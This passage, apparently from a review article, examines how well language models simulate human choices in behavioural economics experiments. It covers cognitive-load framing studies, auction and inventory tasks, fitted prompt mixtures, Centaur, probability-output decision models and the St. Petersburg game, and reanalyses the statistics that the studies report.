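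- Investment: someone inherits money and can put it into a moderate-risk or a high-risk company. In some versions, the money is already in one of them.
- College jobs: a professor chooses between a prestigious college and a less prestigious one with a better chance of a permanent post. In some versions, the professor already works at one of them.

Before the decision, about half of the participants had a simple chat of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The others had a demanding chat, in which they might read about four musicians, described mostly by comparison with one another ("twice as many shows"), say which was preferable, and have to remember the details of the fourth. The demanding chat was meant to create cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires. It seems to have worked, since people rated it as much more mentally demanding than the simple chat and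 took nearly twice as long to reply.

In two of the three problems, framing affected people more after the demanding chat than after the simple one. In goal framing, the effect size (Cohen's h) rose from 0.225 to 0.567. The paper's figures imply that the note raised the share choosing public transport from 36 to 48 percent after the simple chat, and from 14 to 39 percent after the demanding one. In risky choice, h rose from 0.205 to 0.730, while status quo effects hardly changed.

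The paper reports both increases as statistically significant, but its standard errors seem to be about half as large as they should be. With 44 people in each group, the standard error of h is √(1/44 + 1/44) = 0.21, while the published intervals imply about 0.11. Using 0.21, the increase is about 1.1 standard errors in goal framing and 1.7 in risky choice, so either could be chance. The companion paper uses both calculations. For almost the same estimate of the budget effect, one table gives an interval of 0.43 to 1.15 and another 0.60 to 0.96. The increases may still be real, because earlier psychology experiments also found stronger framing effects under load.

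The groups in the status quo problems also had surprisingly different proportions of women and men. Among people who had the simple chat before the investment problem, 45 of the 58 whose money was already in the moderate-risk company were women, compared with 10 of the 54 whose money was in the high-risk one. Random assignment would hardly ever produce such a difference. The companion paper adjusts for sex and country in its human analysis, but the models also received these details, which could affect the simulated differences between versions.

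### Three roles and three amounts of information

Each simulated participant corresponded to a real one. The researchers gave the models one of three role instructions:

- The minimal role said only "You are a participant in a research study."
- The natural role described the model as a human participant and asked for answers "as naturally as you would in everyday life".
- The biased role told the model to act as a human who is "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", naming framing, status quo bias and anchoring, and to avoid overthinking.

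The experiment also varied how much information the model received. In one condition, it received only the decision problem, with no role. In another, it also received a role and the person's demographic details, such as age, sex and nationality. In the fullest condition, it received the transcript of the person's chat as well. Because the role and the demographic details were added together, comparing the first two conditions cannot separate their effects.

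The human participants knew about the withheld chat, so leaving it out gave the model less information than the person it simulated. If matching the model's information to the person's makes its decisions more human-like, the fullest condition should produce the most human-like decisions.

### What the roles did to GPT-4.1

The table shows the size of each bias (h) in the fullest condition. Asterisks mark effects that the paper reports as statistically significant.

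| Problem | Chat | People | Minimal role | Natural role | Biased role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | Simple | 0.205 | 1.770* | 1.252* | 0.690* |
| Risky choice | Demanding | 0.730* | 2.447* | 2.299* | 0.810* |
| Attribute framing | Simple | 0.291 | 0.648* | 0.902* | 1.170* |
| Attribute framing | Demanding | 0.135 | 0.244 | 0.115 | 0.928* |
| Goal framing | Simple | 0.225 | 2.216* | 2.089* | 0.347 |
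| Goal framing | Demanding | 0.567* | 1.976* | 1.820* | 0.744* |
| Budget allocation | Simple | 0.779* | 1.503* | 0.990* | 2.781* |
| Budget allocation | Demanding | 0.794* | 0.891* | 0.596* | 2.783* |
| Investment | Simple | 0.082 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 2.766* |
| Investment | Demanding | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.758* |
| College jobs | Simple | 0.463* | 2.776* | 2.777* | 2.193* |
| College jobs | Demanding | 0.577* | 2.773* | 2.773* | 2.625* |

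The paper's main measure is how often the model and people agree on whether there is a significant bias. GPT-4.1 agreed with people in nine of the 12 comparisons (75 percent) in the minimal and natural roles, and in seven (58 percent) in the biased role. In every disagreement, GPT-4.1 showed a bias that people did not.

Agreement was also 75 percent when GPT-4.1 received only the problem, so neither the role nor the extra information helped on this measure. For GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version, agreement rose from four of 12 with only the problem to ten of 12 with the minimal role, the demographics and the chat.

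This measure is lenient because it ignores the size of the bias. In goal framing after the demanding chat, the effect was 1.976 for the minimal role and 0.567 for people, which still counts as agreement. On average, GPT-4.1's effects differed from people's by 1.05 in the minimal role, 0.95 in the natural role and 1.31 in the biased role. A model with no bias would have differed by only 0.41.

A temperature of zero explains part of the exaggeration. The demographics and transcripts often made no difference to the choice, so whole groups chose the same option and the effect was either close to zero or very large. In college jobs, GPT-4.1 in the minimal role kept nearly every simulated professor at their current college, which gives an effect size (h) of about 2.8. After the demanding chat, 71 percent of the people who started at the prestigious college stayed there, and 57 percent of those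 who started at the other college stayed.

Temperature is probably not the whole explanation, since higher settings often add little variety. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier tests in which wording a choice as a gain or a loss sometimes affected instruction-tuned models more strongly than usual.

The biased role came closest to people in goal framing, with effects of 0.347 and 0.744, and it reproduced the increase after the demanding chat. In budget allocation, the same prompt made every simulated participant keep the existing split, whichever it was. The effect was 2.781, compared with 0.779 among people. In the investment problem, the prompt created a very large status quo effect where people had almost none. A researcher who had tested only goal framing could reasonably have concluded that the prompt worked.

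The biased role also names the biases that the experiment was testing, which gives the model information that participants lacked. GPT-4.1 could therefore recognise a status quo problem and supply the expected answer. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes similar behaviour when prompts reported the results of human experiments. Language models copied the reported bias about equally whether the study had more than 10,000 participants or fewer than 50. The models answered least rationally when the prompts reported the human studies with the largest departures from rationality.

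An instruction to be "highly susceptible" doesn't specify how large the bias should be, and the right size differs between problems. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, found that ordinary role descriptions produced inconsistent biases across models. For example, simulated economists were not reliably less prone to framing effects than simulated laypeople. Their toolkit avoids vague wording by letting researchers set the amount of bias numerically, but researchers still need human data to choose the number.

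### What the earlier chat added

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 predicted the matching person's choice. When the model had a role, it was the minimal one. Each problem had two options, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Problem | Problem only | With role and demographics | With the chat as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Attribute framing | 47% | 48% | 48% |
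| Goal framing | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Budget allocation | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| College jobs | 61% | 56% | 53% |

Withholding the chat lowered accuracy from 63 to 47 percent in goal framing and from 76 to 62 percent in the investment problem. It made little difference elsewhere.

GPT-4.1's choices changed most clearly for the 44 people who had the demanding chat and then chose how to travel without seeing the note on emissions. Of these, 38 chose the car. GPT-4.1 chose public transport for all 44 when it had only the problem, and for 31 when it also had the role and demographics. With the chat, it chose the car for all 44. Its accuracy in this group rose from 14 percent with only the problem to 86 percent with the chat, but with the chat it was wrong about all six people who chose public transport.

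The investment problem produced a similar result. The high-risk company has a 40 percent chance of doubling in value and a 30 percent chance of losing 40 percent, for an expected return of 28 percent. The moderate-risk company's expected return is only 9 percent, yet about three-quarters of people chose it, whatever they had inherited. With only the problem, GPT-4.1 must mostly have chosen the high-risk company, because its answers matched people's choices just 28 percent of the time. This fits the tendency of models without a role to follow expected value more closely than people do. With the role, the demographics and the chat, it predicted that almost everyone would choose the moderate-risk company and did not identify any of the 78 people who chose the high-risk one.

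The improvement therefore came from learning which answer was more popular, not who would give it. Always predicting the moderate-risk company would also have been right 76 percent of the time. In goal framing, the paper's figures imply that always predicting the car would have scored 66 percent, slightly more than GPT-4.1 did with the chat. Pilli and Nallur report that GPT-4.1's best accuracy across the three status quo problems was 68.5 percent, in the natural role. By my count of the choices implied by their accuracy tables, always naming each problem's most popular answer would have scored the same.

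The companion paper's tables are inconsistent on two of these counts. One table lists 42 of 54 people as keeping their money in the high-risk company, which would be a very strong status quo effect. The accuracy tables show that those 42 chose the moderate-risk company, and only this reading fits the reported effect of almost zero. The accuracy tables also imply that 25 of 51 people, not 26, kept the 60–40 budget. This explains the reported effect of 0.79, since 26 would give 0.83.

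### Which part of the chat mattered

To test whether GPT-4.1 was using what people had said, the researchers replaced the people's replies with randomly generated text and kept the chatbot's messages. Accuracy hardly changed, so GPT-4.1 was apparently responding to the chatbot's questions or to the presence of a conversation, and very little to what each person said.

One possible explanation is that the chat worked as a stronger role instruction. The transcript presented the person's replies as the model's own earlier turns, so the model had answered as a participant for several turns before the decision came up. This may have made it less inclined to recommend the greener trip or the better investment. The researchers did not test this explanation. A chat in which the model answered as an assistant would help test it by keeping the conversation but removing the role.

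The random-text result doesn't show that models ignore personal information in general, because these replies might not have helped even a perfect forecaster. Someone's opinion of pop music is a poor guide to how they will travel or invest. Earlier behaviour is more useful when it comes from the same task. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, studied repeated persuasion games and found that the history of play was important for predicting people's decisions. Predictions improved substantially when the language models' own choices depended on that history in a similar way to people's.

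The researchers also tested whether the models reproduced the effect of the demanding chat. They ranked the six problems by how much the bias grew after it, once for people and once for the model, and compared the rankings. If d is the difference between a problem's two ranks, the rank correlation for six problems is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/35.

For GPT-4.1, Σd² was 14 in the minimal and natural roles, giving a ρ of 0.60, and 8 in the biased role, giving a ρ of 0.77. With only six problems, ρ has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The human ranking is also unreliable, since none of the changes in people's biases was clearly larger than chance would produce. The higher correlation is therefore very weak evidence that the biased role made GPT-4.1 respond to load as people do.

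Tests of which part of the demanding chat mattered gave conflicting results. In the main paper, GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.77 when the chat contained only the request to remember details and 0.03 when it contained only the numerical comparisons, so the researchers concluded that the memory request mattered. But in the companion paper, which uses a different measure and only the status quo problems, both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini came closer to people with the numerical comparisons.

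### Other models

The researchers ran the same test on six other models. For each model, the table shows how many of the 12 comparisons matched the human result on whether a bias was present, and the rank correlation for the effect of the demanding chat.

| Model | Agreement, minimal role | Agreement, natural role | Agreement, biased role | ρ, minimal role | ρ, biased role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
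| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | −0.77 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 7 | 8 | −0.43 | −0.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 7 | 8 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | −0.03 | −0.71 |
| Qwen3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

People showed a significant bias in six of the 12 comparisons, so a model that was always biased would score 6. Most differences between models are only one or two comparisons, too few to rank them. GPT-5's score of 4 in the minimal role stands out more. In that role, it reproduced none of the four significant human effects on the status quo problems.

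The biased role had opposite effects on the two larger OpenAI models. It raised GPT-5's agreement from 4 to 8 and lowered GPT-4.1's from 9 to 7. GPT-5 also predicted individual status quo choices better in the biased role (61.5 percent) than in the minimal role (53.2 percent), while GPT-4.1 fell from 67.5 to 55.3 percent. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it may have needed stronger prompting to depart from rational choice. A role instruction tuned on one model can therefore make another model's decisions less human-like.

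## The missing variation in simulated answers and what human data adds

In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer for every simulated participant in a group. Digital twins varied less than their human counterparts on 154 of 164 outcomes. This reduced variation has at least three causes.

The first is training. Developers adjust an assistant until its answers earn high predicted ratings. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result gives an answer y a probability proportional to

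p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is the answer's probability before this training, r(y) is its predicted rating, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their ratings differ by only 0.5. With β at 0.1, the odds between them become exp(5), or about 148 to 1. A slight preference among raters can therefore turn into nearly the same answer every time. That suits someone who wants advice, but it makes the model a poor sample of people.

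A low temperature is the second cause, since it makes the top-scoring answer even more likely. The third is that one model stands in for many people. If person i gives answers with an average of mᵢ and a variance of sᵢ² around that average, and everyone answers equally often, then

total variance = variance of the mᵢ + average of the sᵢ².

The first term measures differences between people, and the second measures how much each person varies from one occasion to the next. Raising the temperature increases only the second term, unless the simulated people also have different prompts. For example, in a group of 40 sellers, half might always charge 10 and the other half always charge 50. A model that picks 10 or 50 at random in every round produces the same overall distribution of prices, but all its simulated sellers average about 30. A researcher using the model to count the sellers who never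 charge less than 40 would find none, although half of the real sellers never do.

### Sixty auctions

Feng and colleagues measured the missing variation in an auction task that 40 students had each repeated for 60 rounds. In each round, the student offered an item to computerised bidders after setting a reserve price between 0 and 100, the lowest price they would accept. If at least two bidders were willing to pay the reserve price, the seller earned the second-highest bid. If only one was, the seller earned the reserve price, and if none was, the seller earned nothing. The number of bidders was 1, 4, 7 or 10.

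GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each played 40 agents, who were given the students' ages, genders, races and fields of study. A second task, with results reported for GPT-4o, was about inventory. In each of 30 rounds, a vendor ordered newspapers before knowing the demand, which was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order depends on the profit margin. If a paper costs $4 and sells for $10, the vendor should order enough to meet demand 60 percent of the time, which is 180 papers.

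The agents played without guidance, with an instruction to seek or avoid risk, or by imitation. For imitation, GPT-4o received one person's first 30 auction rounds (or first 15 inventory rounds) and had to continue as that person. The table gives GPT-4o's results, with entropy in bits and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance from people's decisions.

| Condition | Auction price, mean (SD) | Entropy | KS | Inventory order, mean (SD) | Entropy | KS |
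|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 (23.2) | 5.08 | – | 163.8 (61.3) | 4.56 | – |
| No guidance | 16.1 (11.7) | 1.43 | 0.41 | 158.4 (20.6) | 1.71 | 0.30 |
| Avoid risk | 20.7 (7.3) | 1.67 | 0.42 | 140.6 (25.6) | 3.05 | 0.37 |
| Seek risk | 81.6 (15.0) | 2.96 | 0.84 | 275.4 (11.9) | 1.89 | 0.88 |
| Imitation | 27.1 (21.9) | 4.62 | 0.05 | 159.3 (43.9) | 3.86 | 0.11 |

An entropy of 5.08 bits corresponds to 34 equally common prices, and 1.43 bits to fewer than three. The Claude models reached 2.9 to 3.0 bits without guidance. In the inventory task, GPT-4o's average order was close to the human average, but the standard deviation of its orders was a third of the human figure.

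Low temperature does not explain these results. The agents ran at a temperature of 1, and the main measures were similar at settings from 0 to 1. Feng and colleagues think training on human ratings is a likely cause, but they did not test this.

They also describe the models' default behaviour as rational, which fits the inventory task better than the auction. The auction instructions showed mostly low-value bidders, with F(v) = (v/100)^(1/3) as the share willing to pay at most v. The standard formula then gives a best reserve price of 100 × (3/4)³, or about 42, however many bidders there are. With a single bidder, GPT-4o set a reserve price of about 2, which earns an average of about 1.5 per round, while a price of 42 earns 10.5. Its total profit still matched people's because competition between bidders usually set the final price. People made a different mistake. They raised their reserve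 prices as the number of bidders grew, reaching nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models' prices levelled off after four.

The risk instructions moved the whole group of agents in one direction. When told to seek risk, GPT-4o priced its item so high that it sold in only 8 percent of rounds. Giving every agent the same attitude cannot reproduce a group of people with different attitudes. A mixture of cautious and bold agents might have come closer, but the study did not test one.

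### What imitation left out

With imitation, the agents' auction prices seem close to people's, with a published KS distance of only 0.05. That figure almost certainly compares the combined prices of all the agents with those of all the people. An average over individual agent-human pairs would be hard to get that low, because even two samples of 30 prices from the same distribution would typically be about 0.2 apart. In an August 2025 preprint of the same study, Feng and colleagues compared each agent with its own human counterpart and reported average distances of about 0.31 for direct imitation and 0.62 without guidance. Chance could account for a good part of the 0.31.

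The imitating agents were still too regular as individuals. In the preprint, Feng and colleagues measured the entropy of each person's prices separately, and three-quarters of people exceeded 2 bits. Agents without guidance rarely exceeded 1.2 bits. Imitation roughly doubled the agents' entropy, but none came near the most variable people, who exceeded 4 bits. In one example, the person suddenly changed strategy, but the model continued smoothly.

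The person's record mattered more than the instruction to copy it. When the prompt told GPT-4o to maximise profit and use the record only for reference, the average distance was 0.40, still well below 0.62. Shuffling or reversing the rounds in the published study gave almost the same results. GPT-4o had apparently picked up which prices a person tended to set, but much less about how that person learned from one round to the next. It also had to give all 30 remaining prices in one reply, so it could not react to a bad result as the person had.

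Repeating each person's first 30 prices would have been a useful comparison because it needs no model, but neither version of the paper includes it. The study also tested imitation only on later rounds by the same people in the same task, so it does not show whether a record from one task would help in another.

### Explaining the experiment and how to reason

In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) try richer guidance that does not require anyone's past decisions. The first stage, context formation, describes the experiment's design to the model, much like Gui and Toubia's unblinding. The second, context navigation, guides its reasoning about the task. They argue that an answer depends on the question, how the person understands the situation and how they reason. If the prompt supplies only the question,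 the model fills in the other two from its training.

Their main test was a shopping experiment. A product is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability, and each period of waiting costs the buyer $1. The wait is one period plus one for every earlier buyer. In one condition nobody knows the product's value, and in the other about half of the shoppers do. In the second condition, a queue is a good sign because informed shoppers buy only when the product is valuable. Uninformed people therefore buy less often when there is no queue, and long waits deter them less.

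The table shows both effects as coefficients from a statistical model of buying. In the human pattern, the first coefficient is negative and the second is positive.

| Participants | Effect on buying with no queue | Effect on how much waiting deters |
|---|---|---|
| People, original study | −1.14 | 0.85 |
| People, two replications | −0.84 and −1.09 | 0.22 and 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, original instructions | 0.59 | −0.97 |
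| GPT-4o, design explained | −0.77 | No estimate possible |
| GPT-4o, design and reasoning explained | −0.42 | 1.60 |

With the original instructions, GPT-4o calculated that the average product was worth $1.75, so it bought when the wait was one period and did not buy when it was longer. Explaining the design made it more cautious but did not make it treat the queue as a clue. It never bought after a longer wait, so there was no variation for estimating the second effect. The navigation prompt told it to start with a belief about what it could not see, consider what the visible clue suggested, and update the belief using both reasoning and intuition. Both effects then had the right sign, but compared with the original study, the first was less than half as large and the second was nearly twice as large.

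The second experiment was a crowdfunding game in which inventors could promise investors a bonus if a project failed to get enough support. Among people, good projects with a bonus got funding more often when inventors chose whether to offer it than when it was assigned at random. GPT-4o showed the opposite effect until it received both kinds of guidance. The third experiment was Gui and Toubia's supermarket task. Explaining the design to GPT-4o was enough to make its purchases fall as the price rose. Before that, it had treated a price of zero as a probable error and declined to buy.

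With both stages, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reproduced the main human finding in all three experiments. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only the description of the design. But Kong and colleagues counted a result as a success if the treatment effect was statistically significant and in the right direction. They did not measure whether the spread of the models' answers matched the spread of people's answers.

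Kong and colleagues also wrote new reasoning guidance for each experiment, based partly on the original researchers' explanation of their results. The method worked in three settings, but each prompt only had to work in the setting it was written for. For the crowdfunding game, the guidance told the model to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and compare expected payoffs. Few people would do that in their heads, so reproducing the human result in this game is weak evidence that the model reasoned like the participants. For a new experiment, they recommend basing the guidance on pilot studies or on the theory under test. If the guidance comes from the theory, the prompt may produce the result that the researcher wants to investigate.

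### Prompts fitted to human choices

Manning and Horton fitted a mixture of prompts to the 11–20 game. The mixture directly addresses differences between people by giving simulated players different ways of reasoning.

They started with ten instructions. Most described how many steps ahead a player thinks, and all but one of those let the player vary between several depths. If P is the human distribution and P_k is the model's distribution under instruction k, the method finds the weights w_k that minimise

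d(P, Σ_k w_k P_k),

where d is a measure of distance, the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. The best mixture gave 47 percent of the weight to players who varied between one and three steps and 34 percent to players who varied between none and five. Most of the rest went to an instruction to pick lower numbers at random.

Without instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of runs, even at a temperature of 1. Manning and Horton measured the mismatch between human and simulated answers with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the human and simulated shares of answer i. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when the model rarely gives an answer that is common among people. The mixture lowered the divergence from 2.7 to 0.3.

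The original game is easy to fit, however. A set of agents that each always picked one fixed number matched the human distribution perfectly but failed when the payoffs changed, while the mixture of reasoners still fit well. In a version where asking for any number below 20 cost the same amount, its divergence from human choices was 0.15, compared with 0.93 for ordinary GPT-4o. In a version that also gave a bonus for choosing 20 when the other player chose 11, it was 0.28, compared with 0.95.

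In two of the four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, the mixture predicted the new participants' choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's data did, even though their data came from real people playing a very similar game.

The largest test used choices by 4,249 people in 1,490 games. The mixture gave people's choices 1.48 times as much probability as a standard model of limited strategic reasoning did, 1.38 times as much as game-theoretic equilibrium, and 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess. It gave them 1.54 times as much as GPT-4o without the instructions, which must therefore have done worse than a uniform guess. Many of these games rewarded cooperation or coordination, so the fitted prompts worked well beyond the game that produced them. But all the games involved choosing a number, and with only about three people per game, the data could not show the full distribution of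 human choices in any one of them.

### Training on millions of choices

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. GPT-4o fine-tuned on the 108 human choices in the 11–20 game matched those choices but failed on a simple variation of the game. Centaur is an attempt to avoid such narrow learning by training on far more tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created it by fine-tuning a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the experiments ranged from risk-taking and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas.

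Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted choices well, both for people whose data they had held back and on tasks outside the training set. But other researchers found that its answers in the 11–20 game still differed from people's, and that it reacted to the changes in the reworded moral scenarios only slightly more than ordinary Llama 3.1 70B did.

Binz and colleagues also reported evidence that Centaur can reproduce differences between people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which is otherwise critical of the model, recounts this evidence. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one place but occasionally to another, and a second choice there may bring a reward. Some people repeat whatever was rewarded, while others consider whether they reached the reward by the usual route or a rare one. When Centaur generated its own choices, its simulated participants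 formed two clusters like the human ones, with a similar share of participants in between, a pattern that noise around a single strategy would not produce.

Predicting a particular person's choices is harder. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on this task was 0.51, so it typically gave the option the person chose a probability of about 60 percent (exp(−0.51)), compared with 50 percent for guessing between two options.

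Critics mostly question what we can learn about the mind from Centaur's predictions. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition". O'Grady (2025), writing for *Science*, reports complaints that it can remember far too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. These are problems for simulation too, because a simulated participant with an impossibly good memory will make different mistakes from a person. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* describes a later study suggesting that Centaur was mainly good at memorising patterns. If so, its accuracy should fall as tasks become less like its training data, and the results on the 11–20 game and the moral scenarios are consistent with that.

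### Models that output probabilities

Decision models, a type of AI model that became popular in 2026, read a description and a list of options and return a probability for each option, rather than sampling one answer at a time. Saxena and colleagues compared ten of them with eight recent language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. They focused mainly on the four decision models with the best scores on general decision benchmarks: Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity's model.

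The first test used an American survey about what households would do with 10 percent more or less income. The models received the demographic details of 1,000 respondents. All four leading decision models came closer to the human distribution than any language model. Most of the language models did worse than a uniform guess, with Kullback-Leibler divergences of 1.22 to 2.47 bits, compared with 0.66 for the guess. Adding "Act like a human" to the prompts did not change the overall result for the four decision models and three language models tested this way.

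The second test covered seven roles in five economic games, such as the dictator and ultimatum games. The leading decision models' answers were closer to people's than the language models' answers were in 79 of 80 comparisons of Wasserstein distance. But people's answers were sometimes spread almost evenly, so a uniform guess also did well. The best decision model beat the uniform guess by only 2.4 percent of the answer range, and Jev did worse than it. Much of the decision models' advantage over language models came from spreading their answers widely.

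Language models were better at finding the most typical answers. Saxena and colleagues measured this by the chance that a random answer from the model is more common among people than a random human answer. Every language model beat the leading decision models on this measure, and several beat people. A model that always gives the most common human answer gets the highest possible score, so bunching around that answer improves this score even though it worsens the distance scores. The format may also have hurt the decision models. People and language models could name any number, but in one version the decision models had to choose from 5, 15, 25 and so on, which ruled out an even split of 100.

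In the third test, real applicants to a call centre had chosen between two jobs with different pay and working conditions. The best decision model's curve was off by an average of $1.14 an hour, compared with $1.55 for the best language model. These figures exclude the estimated 25 to 30 percent of applicants who chose without paying attention. The estimated share of inattentive choices was below 10 percent for nearly all the models, so even the decision models lacked an important source of human variation.

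The comparison also favoured decision models because it used their probabilities but only single answers from language models. Language models often describe a distribution better than they sample from it, and Saxena and colleagues did not ask them for percentages. However, probabilities alone do not create consistent differences between people. If a decision model gives everyone a 30 percent chance of accepting a job, and a simulation draws a new answer each month, the same person will keep changing their mind at random. Personas can make the probabilities differ from person to person, as in the household survey, but the study did not follow anyone over repeated decisions.

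Saxena and colleagues did not fit the decision models to human choices from any of the three settings, and they suggest doing so as a next step. But all three datasets were public before developers trained the models, so the models may already have learned some of the results.

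## Human-like choices reached by a different process

A model can make the same choice as people for different reasons. Suppose most people prefer a certain $3 to a 10 percent chance of $32. A model might make the same choice because it weighs the risk much as they do, because it always picks the certain option, or because its training data included the experiment's result. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the question. If the certain amount falls to 10 cents, many people will start to gamble, while a model that always picks the certain option will not. Matching people's choices on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model decides the way they do. For example, some models rated well-known moral scenarios almost exactly as people did, but their ratings barely changed when a few different words changed the meaning.

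A full test needs people who face the same changes as the model. Several of the studies lack this human comparison group and instead compare models with published findings or with a theory of how people choose.

### A game with an infinite expected value

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins $2ⁿ, so the prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second and $8 on the third. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds $1 to the expected value:

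½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play the St. Petersburg game once, but people usually offer only a few dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the player has a three-quarters chance of winning no more than $4.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. Twenty-six gave a finite bid at a temperature of 0.7, with a median of $10, and 25 did at a temperature of zero, with a median of $20. These bids are modest but still several times what people typically offer.

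The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of $2²⁰ (about $1 million) if none landed heads. Each of the 20 possible prizes for heads adds $1 to the expected value, and the prize for 20 tails adds another $1, for a total of $21. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models bid exactly $21, although this count would also include any infinite bids.

Excessive rationality does not fully explain this result. The shortened game never pays more than the original, so it cannot be worth more. But at least half of the finite bids for the original game were $10 or less, so at least 11 models offered more for the shortened one. Perhaps the models calculate a bid when the calculation gives a usable number, and otherwise name a sum that sounds reasonable. Huang and colleagues raise the possibility that models name reasonable-sounding sums, but they did not examine the models' internal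 computations.

They also varied the number of games, the player's money and the player's job. The table shows how many of the 28 models bid at the mathematical limit at a temperature of zero, and what happened when they added "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt.

| Change to the game | Pattern counted as human-like | Models at the limit | Improved by the human prompt | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
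| Coin stops after 20 tosses | Lower bid than in the original game | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| 100 games, with $10,000 to spend | Higher bid than for one game with $100, but below $100 per game | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| $100 or $10,000 to spend | Higher bid with more money, but not all of it | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Low-, middle- or high-paid job | Bid rises with pay | 0 | 3 | 21 |

Across all four changes, the human prompt improved 23 of 112 response patterns, left 73 unchanged, and made five worse. The other 11 were already human-like and stayed so. Of the 23 improved patterns, 16 reached the human-like category, and seven moved away from the mathematical limit without becoming human-like. In the original game, the prompt lowered the bids of four models and raised the bids of seven.

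The human prompt worked better when models had to state the expected value before bidding. With this requirement, the prompt improved 14 models in the 20-toss game, compared with one without it, and 41 of the 112 patterns overall. Stating the expected value first may help a model treat the bid as a separate question, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

The study tested no people and used published findings as its benchmark. Its human-like category is also rough. In earlier experiments, stopping the game early hardly changed people's bids, so a model that offered $3 for both versions would have behaved much like a person but not counted as human-like. Huang and colleagues also excluded models that could not work out the expected value, which probably raised the share of exact answers. These limitations do not make $21 a typical human bid.

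### Jam as a treat or a staple

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested models against a theory of human choice that Shleifer had helped to develop. In the theory, a shopper first recognises what kind of purchase this is, using the surroundings and memories of similar purchases. In a farm shop, jam may seem like a treat, while in a convenience store it may seem like a staple. The shopper then values the jam at

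u = α_Q · quality − α_P · price,

where the weights α_Q and α_P depend on the kind of purchase. Treating the jam as a luxury raises the weight on quality relative to the weight on price.

The researchers gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of everyday products, such as a chef's knife. Most questions included a cue that suggested either pleasure, such as the shopper having just earned a small reward, or practicality, such as the shopper making an ordinary purchase. Every model chose the premium version more often after the pleasure cues, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so. The reward cue had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account had the smallest.

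The same change in choices can come from different calculations. Suppose a fancy jam is 10 points better than an ordinary one and costs $1 more, and a shopper normally subtracts 12 points per extra dollar. The total is −2, so the shopper buys the ordinary jam. A person who sees jam as a treat might subtract only 4 points per dollar, for a total of +6. A model might still subtract 12 but add 8 points to anything fancy, so its total is also +6 and both buy the fancy jam. If the fancy jam instead costs $2 more than the ordinary one, the person's total is +2 and the model's is −6, so only the person still buys it.

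To look for such differences, Sun and colleagues varied the price and quality of the premium products. They measured the effects in ten models, because the other two did not reveal the probabilities of their answers. The theory predicts that a pleasure cue makes a shopper less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, 62 percent showed one, and 12 percent showed neither. If each change had gone in a random direction, 25 percent would have shown both and 25 percent neither. The 26 percent is therefore hardly evidence for the theory's account of how the cues work, but the changes were not entirely random, because only 12 percent of combinations showed neither.

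The models' choices also responded to price and quality in the expected directions. Doubling the premium version's relative price lowered its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised the share by 44 points.

The models did better on the part of the theory about recognising whether a purchase is practical or pleasurable. They chose the premium version 49 percent of the time when eight earlier examples in the prompt all had practical cues, compared with 74 percent when all eight had pleasure cues. The cues had the most effect on products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly pleasurable, like watercolour paints. These results fit the theory, but Sun and colleagues note that other processes could also produce them.

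In four Qwen 3 models, a cue that explicitly told the shopper to focus on either the experience or the practical tradeoffs produced both predicted changes, but only in thinking mode. Thinking had inconsistent effects with the less explicit cues.

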